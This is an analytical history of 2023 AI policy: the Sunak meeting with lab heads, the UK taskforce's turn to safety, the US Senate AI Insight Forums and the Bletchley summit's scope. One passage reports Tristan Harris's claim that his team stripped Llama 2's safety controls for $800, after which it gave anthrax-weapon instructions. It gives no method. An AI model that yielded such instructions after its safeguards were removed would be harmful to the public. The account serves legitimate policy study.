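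The sentence on risks includes both frames, since disinformation is a present harm, but it leaves out bias, surveillance and working conditions. It also doesn't attribute the risks to anyone. Four parties presumably approved the text, so it is very good evidence of what they were all willing to publish but almost no evidence of who raised what. They met in the evening and published it the same day, so somebody had probably drafted much of it beforehand.

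News organisations emphasised different parts of the meeting. Reuters led with the promise that society would benefit, in a report the Philippine Inquirer reprinted as *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits* (2023). The British broadcaster LBC put the dangers in its headline, *Sunak and AI leaders discuss ‘existential threats’ and disinformation fears*. The Guardian went furthest, reporting that No 10 had acknowledged an existential risk from AI for the first time.

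The Guardian's "first" is plausible as a description of what Downing Street had said in public, but it does not mark the moment the idea reached the government. LBC's *AI pioneer warns Government offering little defence against threat of technology* (2023) reports that eleven days earlier Stuart Russell, who had once advised Downing Street, told The Times that ministers preferred a light touch even though civil servants had warned them of a possible existential threat. Russell had been consulting on the pause letter two months before and wanted stricter rules, and he may have heard of the warnings second-hand. However, he spoke before the meeting, so hindsight cannot have shaped his remark.

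Someone posted the statement on the Effective Altruism Forum the same day under the title *Rishi Sunak mentions "existential threats" in talk with OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic CEOs* (2023). The next day one reader welcomed a shift in the "political narrative". Soon afterwards another, Spencer Becker-Kahn, suggested removing the quotation marks from the title because they made the phrase look like a quotation from Sunak, which it was not. One of the company heads may have raised existential threats, or an official may have added the phrase to a draft. Many of the forum's readers would have been pleased to find a prime minister using the phrase, so a correction from one of them deserves some extra trust.

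### What people remembered later

Billy Perrigo's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (TIME, January 2025) describes the meeting in much more detail. The visitors posed for photographs with Sunak, then sat facing him and his officials at the long table in the cabinet room. After some polite talk about economic opportunities, Sunak surprised them by saying he wanted to discuss the risks. He asked why they had signed a worrying declaration that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He also invited them to Britain's planned November summit, and each agreed to let the government test new models before release. Perrigo attributes the account of Sunak's questions to two people "with knowledge of the meeting".

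The declaration can only be the extinction statement, which came out six days after the meeting. Sunak may have known about it in advance, since the organisers had been collecting signatures from the laboratories and an adviser could have heard. Otherwise the informants, recalling the meeting twenty months later, mistakenly placed the following week's news in it. Sunak's briefing paper for the meeting would probably settle the matter, and it is specific enough to seek through a freedom of information request.

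The mention of November also looks like hindsight, because in mid-June the government was still saying only that the summit would take place "later this year". Ritchie and colleagues, relying on Manancourt's article, write that the company heads urged Sunak to hold a summit, whereas in TIME's version Sunak invited them to one. Both could have happened within the same hour, but the first account would lead readers to credit the companies with the idea, and the second the prime minister.

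Sunak gave his recollection of the meeting to the New York Times in May 2026, in an article that the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). He remembered the company heads telling him that AI was improving faster and faster, and that this would matter greatly for national security, employment and the work of government. The speed, he said, was "surprising even to them". He was at the table and gave his name, so his account is easier to attribute than anonymous ones. But he was speaking three years later, and as the former prime minister whom the article credits with creating the institute. The printed part of his recollection mentions jobs, which the joint statement did not list as a risk, but not existential threats. The reporter may have chosen those parts, or Sunak may by then have found jobs and security easier to talk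 about.

*The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), a New Statesman report on AI in British government, covers earlier events but does not describe the May meeting. Dunn interviewed dozens of people, most of whom asked for anonymity. He writes that Hassabis briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, and that Altman played Sunak a convincing deepfake of his own voice early that year. Dunn also credits Henry de Zoete, an entrepreneur who became Sunak's AI adviser. De Zoete told Simon Case, then head of the civil service, that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had warned the White House that they did not fully understand their own models, and he arranged for the British government to hear the same briefing.

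### Checking the accounts against ministers' meetings

UK government departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, which can be used to check some of the later stories. *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings, January to March 2023* (2023) and *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings, April to June 2023* (2023) cover the prime minister. *DSIT ministerial meetings, April to June 2023* (2023) covers ministers in the technology department, and *Cabinet Office ministerial meetings, April to June 2023* (2023) covers those in the Cabinet Office. Together, the lists show a good deal of contact before 24 May.

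| Date in 2023 | Minister | Visitor | Listed purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 February | Sunak | OpenAI | Uses of AI in public services; demonstration of a language model |
| 24 April | Sunak | DeepMind | Opportunities and risks of frontier AI; the UK's role |
| 26 April | Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary | DeepMind | AI |
| 27 April | Donelan | Anthropic | AI |
| 10 May | Smith; Jonathan Berry, AI minister | Geoffrey Hinton | AI |
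| 18 May | Alex Burghart, Cabinet Office minister | Hinton | AI risks |
| 22 May | Smith | Entrepreneur First, a start-up investor | AI |
| 24 May | Sunak | DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI | Risks and opportunities of frontier AI |
| 26 May | Sunak | Alphabet, Google's parent company | The AI white paper, guardrails and Google's UK investments |

The lists support Dunn on the main points. They show that OpenAI demonstrated a model to Sunak in early 2023 and that DeepMind discussed risks with him a month before the three company heads came together. The lists name organisations, not people, so they cannot confirm that Altman and Hassabis were there or that anybody played a deepfake. The February entry also concerns public services, so the same demonstration could have served as both a warning and a sales pitch.

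They also show that Dunn misdates Hinton's warning to Burghart, placing it shortly after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, when it took place six months later. Dunn's date for de Zoete's arrival in Downing Street, 2022, is doubtful too. Civil Service World's *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* dates his work as Sunak's adviser from 2023, after he joined the Cabinet Office's board in 2020, though he may well have been helping informally before he had the title. Dunn's informants seem to be reliable about whom they met and what they talked about, but less reliable about dates.

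Officials wrote the meeting purposes given in Sunak's April to June list, and the version now online dates from October 2023. Its entries refer to "frontier AI", a term that appears neither in the April announcement of the taskforce nor in the joint statement of May, so somebody probably wrote or edited them after the term had become common. The entries are therefore good evidence that the meetings took place, but weaker evidence of how Sunak's office described them to the visitors at the time.

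The three later accounts are mostly compatible because they describe different moments. DeepMind could have briefed Sunak in April, Sunak could have used what he had learned to press the three visitors in May, and they could have answered that the technology was moving faster than they had expected. Their surprise is harder to accept, because DeepMind had discussed risks with Sunak a month earlier and the sentence on existential threats may already have been in a draft statement. Perhaps Sunak's bluntness or the sudden change of subject surprised them. People who retell a meeting also tend to make its turning point more dramatic.

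The likely informants help to explain the differences. TIME's phrase "with knowledge of the meeting" could mean people who were in the room or people who heard about it afterwards. At least one of its two informants was probably a British official or adviser, because much of the rest of the article comes from the government's side, including what officials privately admitted about later negotiations with the companies, and the scene shows Sunak asking the hard questions. Case spoke to Dunn on the record about a later cabinet meeting, and the story of de Zoete's warning probably came from Case, de Zoete or someone one of them had told. De Zoete's role in it is hard to judge because the story may be his own account.

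None of the three company heads has given a version in these articles. The published story of the meeting is the British one.

### When the taskforce began and when it changed

The New York Times reported that the institute "originated from" the Downing Street meeting, but it does not quote Sunak as saying so. The claim combines the creation of the body with the decision to focus it on the dangers of advanced models, which the government's announcements date separately.

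On 24 April, a month before the meeting, ministers announced £100 million for the taskforce to work on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The UK government's press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, traces the taskforce to the Integrated Review Refresh, a March update of foreign and security policy. The taskforce was to give Britain its own "sovereign" capability in these models and spread their use, spending the money on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services. Officials expected the first pilots within six months. The press release also includes a prediction that widespread adoption could triple the growth of national productivity.

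Safety was already part of the plan in April. Britain was to be a "global standard bearer" for it, and Donelan said the taskforce would prioritise the models' safety and reliability. But the press release presents safety mainly as a way to win the trust of businesses and the public so that they would use AI. Jordan Pieters posted the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum the next day, in *UK Government announces £100 million in funding for Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023), and concluded that its main motive appeared to be economic growth. He was an outsider relying on a press release, but he wrote before anybody knew what the taskforce would become.

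The taskforce's purpose shifted towards safety in stages. On 12 June Sunak told a technology conference in London that leading on AI also meant leading on AI safety. On 18 June the government named Hogarth as chair in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, which made safety research before the summit a key focus for the coming months. Hogarth described AI safety as short of resources. "Safety" now meant finding out what dangers the models posed, whereas in April it had mostly meant making them dependable enough to adopt. The announcement kept the older aims but placed them further down.

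The government had promised in April to appoint a chair over the summer, so the meeting cannot be the reason it appointed one, though it could have influenced the choice of Hogarth. He had founded a music start-up and an investment fund, and had co-written an annual report on AI since 2018. He was also an early investor in Anthropic, whose head had met Sunak in May. According to the press release, Hogarth committed to selling his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models, and The Star reported that he sold his Anthropic stake after joining. Reporters later investigated outside influence on the taskforce.

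On 7 September ministers renamed the taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. In their statement to the UK Parliament, they still described the £100 million as money to help Britain adopt safe AI. On 26 October, in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Sunak presented the same money as funding for AI safety and announced that the taskforce would become an institute.

The transfer at the summit a week later shows how much the taskforce had changed. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported for Civil Service World that only the testing and safety research moved into the AI Safety Institute. Finding uses for AI in the public sector and building up British capabilities, which had been the centre of the April announcement, stayed in the technology department. Yet Markson also writes that the government created the taskforce in April to build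 a team that could evaluate the risks of frontier models. Six months after the launch, this trade journal article already gave the taskforce's new purpose as its original one.

So the meeting did not create the taskforce, but it may have given it something to test. If TIME's informants are right, the companies agreed on 24 May to provide models before release, without which no government team could have examined unreleased systems. The joint statement does not mention such an agreement. Sunak made it public on 12 June, when *OpenAI, Google DeepMind to give early access to new AI models* (Hersey, 2023) reported that the companies would share early versions for research and safety. An earlier TIME article, *Matt Clifford* (2024), dates the access deals to June and attributes them to the institute, which did not yet exist.

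Events after 12 June suggest that any agreement made in May was loose. TIME reports that officials worked out what "early or priority access" meant after the announcement. They asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the companies refused. The officials dropped the request once they saw that they could do the tests they wanted through a chat interface. Tech Monitor asked all three companies how access would work, for an article that the New Statesman republished. Only Anthropic replied, with a general expression of support. The company heads may have agreed in the cabinet room because a prime minister was asking, and left their staff to work out the terms later.

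### Other explanations

ChatGPT is a better explanation than the meeting for the taskforce's creation, though a poor one for the turn to safety. Sunak had seen OpenAI's technology in February, and the April press release uses ChatGPT to explain what a foundation model is. But ministers had known about ChatGPT for months when they set up a taskforce devoted largely to adoption, and the chatbot itself did not change between April and June.

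The pause letter cannot have prompted the taskforce, because the review that first announced the taskforce came out on 13 March, about two weeks before the letter. The extinction statement fits the later change much better, since it appeared between the Downing Street meeting and Sunak's speech of 12 June, in which he said that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning of "the most extreme risks of all". The statement gave him a respectable authority to cite. Unless he had seen the text early, it probably did not give him the idea, because his office had put its name to the phrase "existential threats" six days before the statement came out.

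Private warnings are a more likely influence on the government than published ones. Within two weeks in May, Hinton saw three ministers in two departments, and one of Dunn's informants remembers Hinton asking Burghart what a superintelligence on Twitter might persuade people to do. The lists show that such conversations were under way before 24 May, and the joint statement refers to an agreement on AI safety among the G7, the group of large rich democracies. Sunak's government had heard about extreme risks from several sources before the company heads met him. The meeting may have confirmed a view he already held, which would fit Kingdon's remark that some events have an effect because they touch a worry at the back of people's minds.

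A wish for a legacy is a plausible motive for a prime minister whose party was facing an election. The only hint of it in the public texts is their repeated claim that Britain could lead the world, which any government would make about any technology. The motive also does not explain why Sunak chose to emphasise safety, since he could have sought his legacy in the April plan for AI in hospitals and schools.

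The participants themselves tend to credit the advisers, but they differ on which one. The UK government's *Henry De Zoete*, an official biography, credits him with leading the establishment of the institute and the Bletchley summit. He now directs the institute, so the page is in effect an organisation's description of its own head. TIME reports that Matt Clifford, co-founder of Entrepreneur First and chair of a government research agency, helped design the taskforce in the spring of 2023. The April press release supports this, as it names Clifford as the person who would advise on the taskforce's development until a chair was in place. Smith met Entrepreneur First on 22 May, two days before the company heads arrived, which also suggests that Clifford's circle had access to ministers, although the list does not name who came. The two claims are compatible, because designing a taskforce and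 turning it into an institute are different jobs.

Clifford's public remarks that June are more useful than the credits, because he made them while the change was happening. The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023) reported that on television on 5 June he separated near-term risks, such as new recipes for biological weapons and large-scale cyber attacks, from existential ones. Clifford, who was advising Sunak on the taskforce, was distinguishing two sorts of catastrophe, and the everyday harms of software did not come up. The unions and campaigners who wrote to Sunak in October would have started with dismissal by algorithm. Clifford was answering a question about the extinction statement and was probably not trying to exclude them, but his remarks are the kind of unwitting testimony that Marwick values.

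When asked after the summit why Britain had moved early, Clifford told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on technology policy, that much of what happened in 2023 came from Sunak's belief that there was limited time to act. He said DeepMind's presence in London also mattered because it gave politicians access to Hassabis. Clifford's account is more credible because he credited Sunak, whom he advised, when he had reason to claim the credit himself. But Sunak was still prime minister at the time, so Clifford may also have had reason to praise him.

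## The US Senate's closed AI forums

Between September and December 2023, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader of the US Senate, hosted nine private discussions of AI, which he called AI Insight Forums. His co-hosts were Martin Heinrich, also a Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The four senators kept journalists out of nearly all of the proceedings and published no transcript, but many of the roughly 160 guests, who had opposing interests, described what happened. The published story of the Downing Street meeting, by contrast, comes mostly from the British side.

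### Format and guests

Schumer announced the forums in June 2023, saying that ordinary committee hearings were not enough for a subject as large as AI. About three witnesses testify at an ordinary hearing, according to slides on Congress and AI by Wagstaff (2025). Each forum had between 15 and 22 guests, who talked to one another in front of senators and their staff. The guest numbers below come from the lists in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, which Gabby Miller (2023) compiled for the news site Tech Policy Press.

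| Forum | Date in 2023 | Theme | Guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 September | Opening discussion | 22 |
| 2 | 24 October | Innovation | 21 |
| 3 | 1 November | Workforce | 15 |
| 4 | 1 November | High-impact uses, such as lending and health care | 16 |
| 5 | 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 |
| 6 | 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 |
| 7 | 29 November | Transparency and copyright | 19 |
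| 8 | 6 December | Long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios" | 17 |
| 9 | 6 December | National security | 21 |

That makes 165 places. The guest lists show at least four people attending more than one forum, not two as Gabby Miller writes: Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google; Alex Karp of the defence software company Palantir; Eric Fanning of the aerospace industry's trade association; and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation.

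The first forum got by far the most attention. Its guests can be sorted by type using press reports and a list compiled from the news by CDIA, a trade association for consumer data companies.

| Type | Number | Guests |
|---|---|---|
| Current and former heads or founders of technology companies | 12 | Sam Altman, Jack Clark, Clem Delangue, Bill Gates, Jensen Huang, Alex Karp, Arvind Krishna, Elon Musk, Satya Nadella, Sundar Pichai, Eric Schmidt, Mark Zuckerberg |
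| Unions | 3 | Liz Shuler, Meredith Stiehm, Randi Weingarten |
| Researchers and technology critics | 3 | Rumman Chowdhury, Tristan Harris, Deborah Raji |
| Civil rights groups | 2 | Janet Murguía, Maya Wiley |
| Other trade associations | 2 | Eric Fanning, Charles Rivkin |

This list may be missing one person. The Center for Humane Technology's *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023) describes both of its co-founders, Harris and Aza Raskin, as invited speakers, which would bring the total to 23.

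Schumer called the group "very balanced" in *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum*. It was more balanced than the first reported guest lists, which had no women, civil rights leaders or AI researchers, but more than half the guests still came from technology companies. Later forums were more mixed. By the sixth, 44 of 108 guests had come from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (a category in which Gabby Miller includes unions and think tanks) and 14 from universities. Public meetings might not have been more balanced. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) found that participants in a Senate subcommittee's open AI hearings of the same period overwhelmingly represented the technology industry.

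Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that ordinary senators could not ask questions during the first morning, which Schumer moderated. Mike Capps, a software executive who attended the seventh forum, defended holding the forums in private. He told Fortune (2023) that the senators who came wanted to learn and nobody was trying for a partisan moment on television. He also saw around 80 congressional staff taking notes.

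Staff may have been the main audience by the later forums. More than 60 senators came to the first forum, by Schumer's count, but only about 20 came to the second, according to VentureBeat. The Washington Examiner's *Schumer insight forums address workforce and high-risk industries* reported that most listeners on 1 November were staff because the Senate was voting on a spending package. Gabby Miller names only two senators besides the hosts who attended any of the eighth forum.

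### What a prepared statement records

The guests' written statements make up most of the surviving record. Schumer's office published them forum by forum, describing them as "the statements made at the forum" (for example, in *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*). But much of the published text was probably never read aloud. The eighth forum lasted about two hours, so its 17 guests would have had about seven minutes each even if no senator had spoken.

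Like an open letter, a prepared statement shows what its author wanted on the record. Organisations usually draft and approve these statements days earlier, with their members, funders and competitors in mind as well as the senators. Bell's *AI Insight Forum Statement* introduces his group, Fidutam, as the "first and largest civil society group in AI", which mainly shows how Fidutam wished to appear. Haven (2023), in *Written Statement of Janet Haven*, thanks the senators for the chance to speak to them "today", though she must have written this before she spoke. Some guests also published their own copies. For example, Omaar's *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* opens with a summary of what Omaar "argued", as if describing the event.

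Readers cannot tell from a guest's written statement what the guest said to the senators. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant at the fourth forum, wanted to say more about lending algorithms that treat communities of color unfairly, but told Gabby Miller that there was not enough time to raise her hand again.

The senators' own texts have the same weakness. Schumer told the eighth forum that "after our discussion" everyone could agree that unchecked AI posed "both immediate and long-term risks" (Schumer, 2023, *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*). Yet Stuart Russell, whom the pause letter's drafters had consulted, told Gabby Miller that several guests had just put the chance of an AI disaster at zero. Schumer or his staff may have written the statement before the discussion began.

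Other records come closer to the conversation. Guests and senators spoke to reporters in the corridor, and Schumer's office published a transcript of his comments. Some guests posted on social media or recorded podcasts. Bonnie Castillo, the head of a nurses' union, wrote a thread on X about hospital software that overrides nurses' judgment. Others talked to journalists anonymously. Gabby Miller also interviewed guests on the record after each forum. The tracker is the most useful single source because guests with opposing views answered the same reporter while their memories were fresh.

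### Tristan Harris and Mark Zuckerberg

The best-known exchange of the series, between Tristan Harris and Mark Zuckerberg, took place at the first forum and does not appear in any prepared statement. Harris's organisation campaigns against harmful technology. Zuckerberg's company, Meta, had released Llama 2, a language model that anyone could download and modify. Senators were already uneasy about this approach. In June, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal had asked Zuckerberg how an earlier version had leaked onto the internet (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

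The Washington Post reported an exchange between Harris and Zuckerberg within a day or so, citing two people familiar with the meeting who spoke anonymously. The Press Herald, a newspaper in Maine, reprinted the report. According to the report, Harris told the room that his team had needed only $800 and a few hours to remove Llama 2's safety controls, after which the model gave instructions for developing a biological weapon. Zuckerberg retorted that anyone could find that information on the internet.

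A second press account, the following week, relied on two senators who attended and one other person. In this version the weapon was anthrax, and Zuckerberg said the instructions were on YouTube. Harris replied that they were not, and that the model gave more detail than any video. One of the senators remembered the exchange as one of the few moments that caught people's attention, and said the meeting then moved straight to the next speaker. The same senator put the number of panellists at 26, perhaps counting the four hosts as well as the 22 guests.

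The story had a different ending by 2024, when Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims*, summarising a Politico article, reported that Zuckerberg had found the same information with a simple Google search and that the room had burst out laughing. An unnamed official said it "wasn't the slam dunk Harris thought it would be". Benzinga's version is second-hand and, according to a note under the article, was partly produced by an AI tool.

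The first two accounts agree on the core of the exchange. They are probably at least partly independent, because the second had two senators among its three sources, although the Post's unnamed sources could have been among those three. It is therefore reasonable to believe that Harris made the claim and that Zuckerberg replied that the information was already available. The evidence for the search and the laughter is much weaker. Neither early account mentions them, and a senator who remembered the room's reaction would probably have mentioned laughter. Over months of retelling, Zuckerberg's remark that people could look the information up may have become a story that he searched for it himself.

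Neither side said much afterwards that would settle the matter. In a statement to the Post, Harris accused Meta of having "unilaterally decided for the whole world what was 'safe'". Five days after the forum, Harris and Raskin discussed on their podcast how it felt to criticise Meta's model in front of Zuckerberg. The episode's web page corrects a claim Harris made about an OpenAI model's ability to find flaws in software, but it corrects nothing about Llama 2.

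Meta declined to comment to the Post, so its own account is Zuckerberg (2023), *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum*, which the company published "as prepared for delivery". He gives four reasons for releasing models openly: American companies should set the standard, developers can build in safeguards, outside scrutiny makes software more secure, and open access spreads opportunity. Harris's demonstration challenged the second reason, because whoever downloads a model can remove the safeguards. In the early accounts, Zuckerberg does not dispute that Harris's team had done so, but argues that it didn't matter. The prepared remarks include neither this defence nor the challenge that prompted it.

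The accounts also do not establish whether the instructions would have worked. A model can produce a confidently worded recipe that is wrong, and there is no report of anyone asking a biologist to check this one.

### Present harms and frontier risk in the same room

Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher known for work on bias in facial recognition, used the first forum to argue against the idea that AI is dangerous mainly because it might work too well. She told the Post that she had tried to steer the discussion towards errors in systems already in use, particularly errors affecting people whom the data misrepresent. Her example was that GPT-4 had done well on a medical school entrance exam, but that didn't make it fit to answer patients' questions. She thought that day that this had "helped ground conversations".

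Twelve days later, Raji sounded less hopeful in an interview with MIT Technology Review, which Best of AI's *An inside look at Congress's first AI regulation forum* (2023) summarises. She said the forum had been more of an informational rally than a real chance to discuss policy, and she thought the chief executives had exaggerated what AI could do. The two accounts are compatible, since she could have improved a discussion she still thought was poor. The later one is perhaps more candid, because she no longer needed to be polite about the forum.

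In his prepared text, Zuckerberg names safety and access as the two defining issues for AI. He mentions superintelligence as a reason Meta might one day reconsider open release, but does not mention bias, discrimination or jobs. Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, gave the Post an excerpt of her remarks, in which she said working people feared that AI would make their jobs worse or eliminate them. Schumer covered a broader range of subjects in his comments outside the room (*Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*), listing bias, lost jobs and "even the kinds of doomsday scenarios that were mentioned in the room".

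He also reported that every guest raised a hand when asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI. Like signing the extinction statement, raising a hand committed nobody to a particular law. Altman could raise his hand and then tell reporters that some future models perhaps should not be open source, a position that suited his company, which sold access to closed ones.

The dispute over open models did not simply divide people concerned with present harms from those concerned with frontier risk. On 31 October, the Mozilla Foundation published a statement calling it naive to think that tight proprietary control was the only protection against large-scale harm. Raji, a leading researcher on present harms, signed it, as did some Meta employees. This put her closer to Zuckerberg than to Harris on open models, though she had spent the forum arguing that executives exaggerated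 what their systems could do.

In December, Schumer devoted a session to frontier risk. He began by giving each guest 30 seconds or less to state a "p(doom)", an estimate of the probability that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) would be disastrous. One guest anonymously told Axios that this was "kind of surreal" (*What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*, 2023). Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could kill everyone, gave a figure in double digits. Russell objected to the question because the outcome depends on what people decide to do.

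Russell also said that the guests who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest. He named nobody, so this is hard to check. The guests included Aleksander Mądry of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, whose chief executives had both signed the extinction statement. Either man would have contradicted his chief executive by answering zero, and if neither did, financial interest explains less than Russell suggested. Okezue Bell of Fidutam remembered a different argument, about the idea that dealing with discrimination and disinformation now would also reduce the long-term danger. The campaigners who had written to Sunak held a similar view.

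People who warned about frontier AI risk did not always get a hearing. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, attended the forum on innovation. In a press report reposted by the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies, he said he tried to raise the "crazy, reckless race toward superintelligence", but another guest shut him down. Other guests told Gabby Miller that the same forum was civil and encouraging. In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders invited Tegmark and Geoffrey Hinton to another private Senate briefing, this one on the dangers of AI, as Stan (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

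### The roadmap and the shadow report

In May 2024 the four hosts published their conclusions as a policy roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The roadmap is also a retrospective participant record, because the hosts describe their own forums in it. They write that they acted as moderators and promoted "an unvarnished discussion", nearly the word Schumer had used to reporters on the first day. Schumer had opened the eighth forum as a session on "preventing doomsday scenarios", but the roadmap lists it as "Safeguarding Against AI Risks", a milder title that could cover either frame.

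Of the requests made at the forums, the roadmap adopted the one for funding most completely. After the first forum, Schumer mentioned that one guest had asked for $32 billion for innovation. After the second, Rounds said that spending should rise to that amount over three years. The roadmap set a target of $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence. The figure came from the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Schmidt, who attended the first forum. This fits Kingdon's account of policymaking, in which proposals are developed before an opportunity to adopt them arises.

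Other concerns survived in weaker forms:

| Subject | What guests asked for | What the roadmap did |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | A comprehensive national privacy law | Supported one |
| Bias | Compulsory testing of AI tools before and after release | Encouraged committees to explore how AI affects different groups |
| Work | Legal rights for nurses to bargain over AI | Encouraged consultation with unions and other workers' representatives |
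| Open models | Caution from Harris, openness from Zuckerberg and Mozilla | Asked committees to study the differences between open and closed release |
| Extreme risks | Solutions to the problem of losing control of AI | Asked committees to work out when testing before release should be compulsory |

The roadmap therefore treated present harms and frontier risk about equally, including both but setting no firm legal requirement for either. Privacy did better, perhaps because guests from consumer groups and industry had already agreed at the sixth forum that AI legislation needed privacy rules. The roadmap passed the subjects on to Senate committees, as Schumer had said the forums would, and was not itself a bill.

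It is harder to show that a particular statement led to a particular line in the roadmap. Many of the proposals were already circulating in Congress, and a guest whose concern appears in the roadmap may have been repeating something the senators already supported. The notes that Capps saw staff taking would be better evidence, but a senator's office papers belong to the senator, who may keep or destroy them.

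Campaigners answered the official document with a "shadow report", Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat*. Its contributors included an adviser to the campaign group Accountable Tech and several law professors. They complained that Schumer had spent a year on an "opaque" process that included loud and self-serving voices, when he could have held public hearings and advanced legislation.

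The charge of opacity is fair, since the public had to rely on anonymous sources even for the exchange between Harris and Zuckerberg. The contrast with public hearings is less fair, because congressional committees had already held at least ten hearings on AI in 2023 by the day of the first forum, according to the Post, and the Senate held three that same week. The complaint about legislation is stronger. Schumer told the guests in September 2023 that they were laying a foundation for AI policy "that Congress can pass", but eight months later the hosts had produced a list of suggestions for committees.

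## How the scope of the Bletchley summit was set

Between 4 September and 1 November 2023, the British government published at least seven descriptions of the dangers that guests at the Bletchley summit would discuss, and journalists saw a draft of an eighth. Historians can check participants' later accounts against these texts, whereas for the Senate forums they have to rely on what guests remembered. The descriptions changed over those weeks, so a campaigner who complained that the summit ignored bias and an official who insisted that it covered bias could both have been right if they were referring to different weeks.

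| Date in 2023 | Text | Risks listed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 September | Five objectives | Risks from "the most powerful AI systems", with biosecurity as the example |
| 25 September | Introduction to the summit | Misuse and loss of control; bias, misinformation and automation left to other bodies |
| 16 October | Programme for the first day | Misuse, leaps in capability, loss of control, effects on society |
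| 16 October | Draft declaration, seen by Bloomberg | Misuse and control as "the most significant" risks |
| 26 October | Discussion paper | Societal harms, misuse, loss of control |
| 27 October | Press release | "misuse, loss of control and societal harms" |
| 31 October | Introduction, updated | The same as on 25 September |
| 1 November | Bletchley Declaration | Risks in daily life, then frontier risks |

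### From five objectives to four sessions

On 4 September the UK government announced five objectives for the summit: a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI, a process for international collaboration, safety measures for individual organisations, subjects for joint research, and ways to show that safe AI could do good. Officials kept these objectives to the end but changed the list of risks the summit would cover. In September they limited it to risks "created or significantly exacerbated by the most powerful AI systems", and their only example was information that could undermine biosecurity. The UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a ministerial statement of 19 September, repeats the phrase and the example. Because of the word "exacerbated", an old problem such as disinformation could qualify if powerful models made it worse.

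On 25 September officials set out a more specific scope in the introduction to the UK government's guidance, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). They named two categories of risk: misuse, such as AI helping someone carry out a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems. They wrote that they did not want to minimise misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation, but thought these "best addressed by the existing international processes" and by each country's own policies, which in Britain meant the white paper. Yet in the same document they defined AI safety as preventing and reducing many types of harm from AI, including psychological and economic ones. That definition would include harm from a biased hiring tool, although they had chosen not to focus the summit on bias.

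The introduction first appeared on 25 September, according to the UK government's log of changes, although the page now carries the words "Updated 31 October 2023". The log's three later entries record a new date for an online question session with Donelan, a summary of consultations and a list of attendees. None concerns the scope. An older copy, the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit*, remains on the website of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley. Its passages on the two risks and on bias match the 31 October text, apart from details such as capital letters.

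However, the log may be incomplete. The glossary defines AI as "products and services" with certain features in the older copy and as "software" in the later one, and the log does not mention this edit, though the two formats may have differed from the start. The older copy is therefore better evidence than the log that the wording on risks did not change in October. But it already gives the new date for Donelan's session, so it is not the first edition, and the log is the only evidence for the wording on 25 September.

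On 16 October the UK government published the summit programme. On the first day, delegates would split up to discuss misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and "Risks from the Integration of Frontier AI into Society". The last heading covered election disruption, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality. Three weeks earlier the organisers had left bias to other bodies. They may not have seen this as a change of mind, because they had written only that the summit would "particularly focus" on misuse and loss of control. But the government did not rewrite the earlier introduction, so both accounts were on its website on the eve of the summit.

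The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023), a press release of 27 October, gives the summit's focus as managing risks "such as misuse, loss of control and societal harms". "Societal harms" was new, and probably came from the discussion paper that the government had released the day before, which uses the same three risks as headings.

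Officials had limited the summit by type of risk and by type of system. The programme relaxed the limit on risks, so delegates could discuss, for example, a chatbot that gave worse advice to some users than to others. The limit on systems stayed in place from September to late October. The summit therefore still did not cover, for example, simple scoring software that an employer used to decide whom to dismiss, because that software was not frontier AI.

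### Where "frontier AI" came from

The linguist Brigitte Nerlich traced the history of the term "frontier AI" in *Frontier AI*, an October 2023 post on the blog Making Science Public. The Oxford English Dictionary had no entry for the term, only for "frontier" as an adjective meaning at the cutting edge, with a 1955 example about guided missiles. In Nexis, a news database, she found the first uses in about 2018, quite a few of them in Chinese sources. That March, China Daily reported a minister's promise to train experts in "frontier AI-related science issues". She found nine articles in Scopus, a database of scholarly work, the earliest a 2019 paper on health care by Chinese researchers. In these examples, "frontier" meant little more than "new", and the writers mostly applied it to research, not to a class of models.

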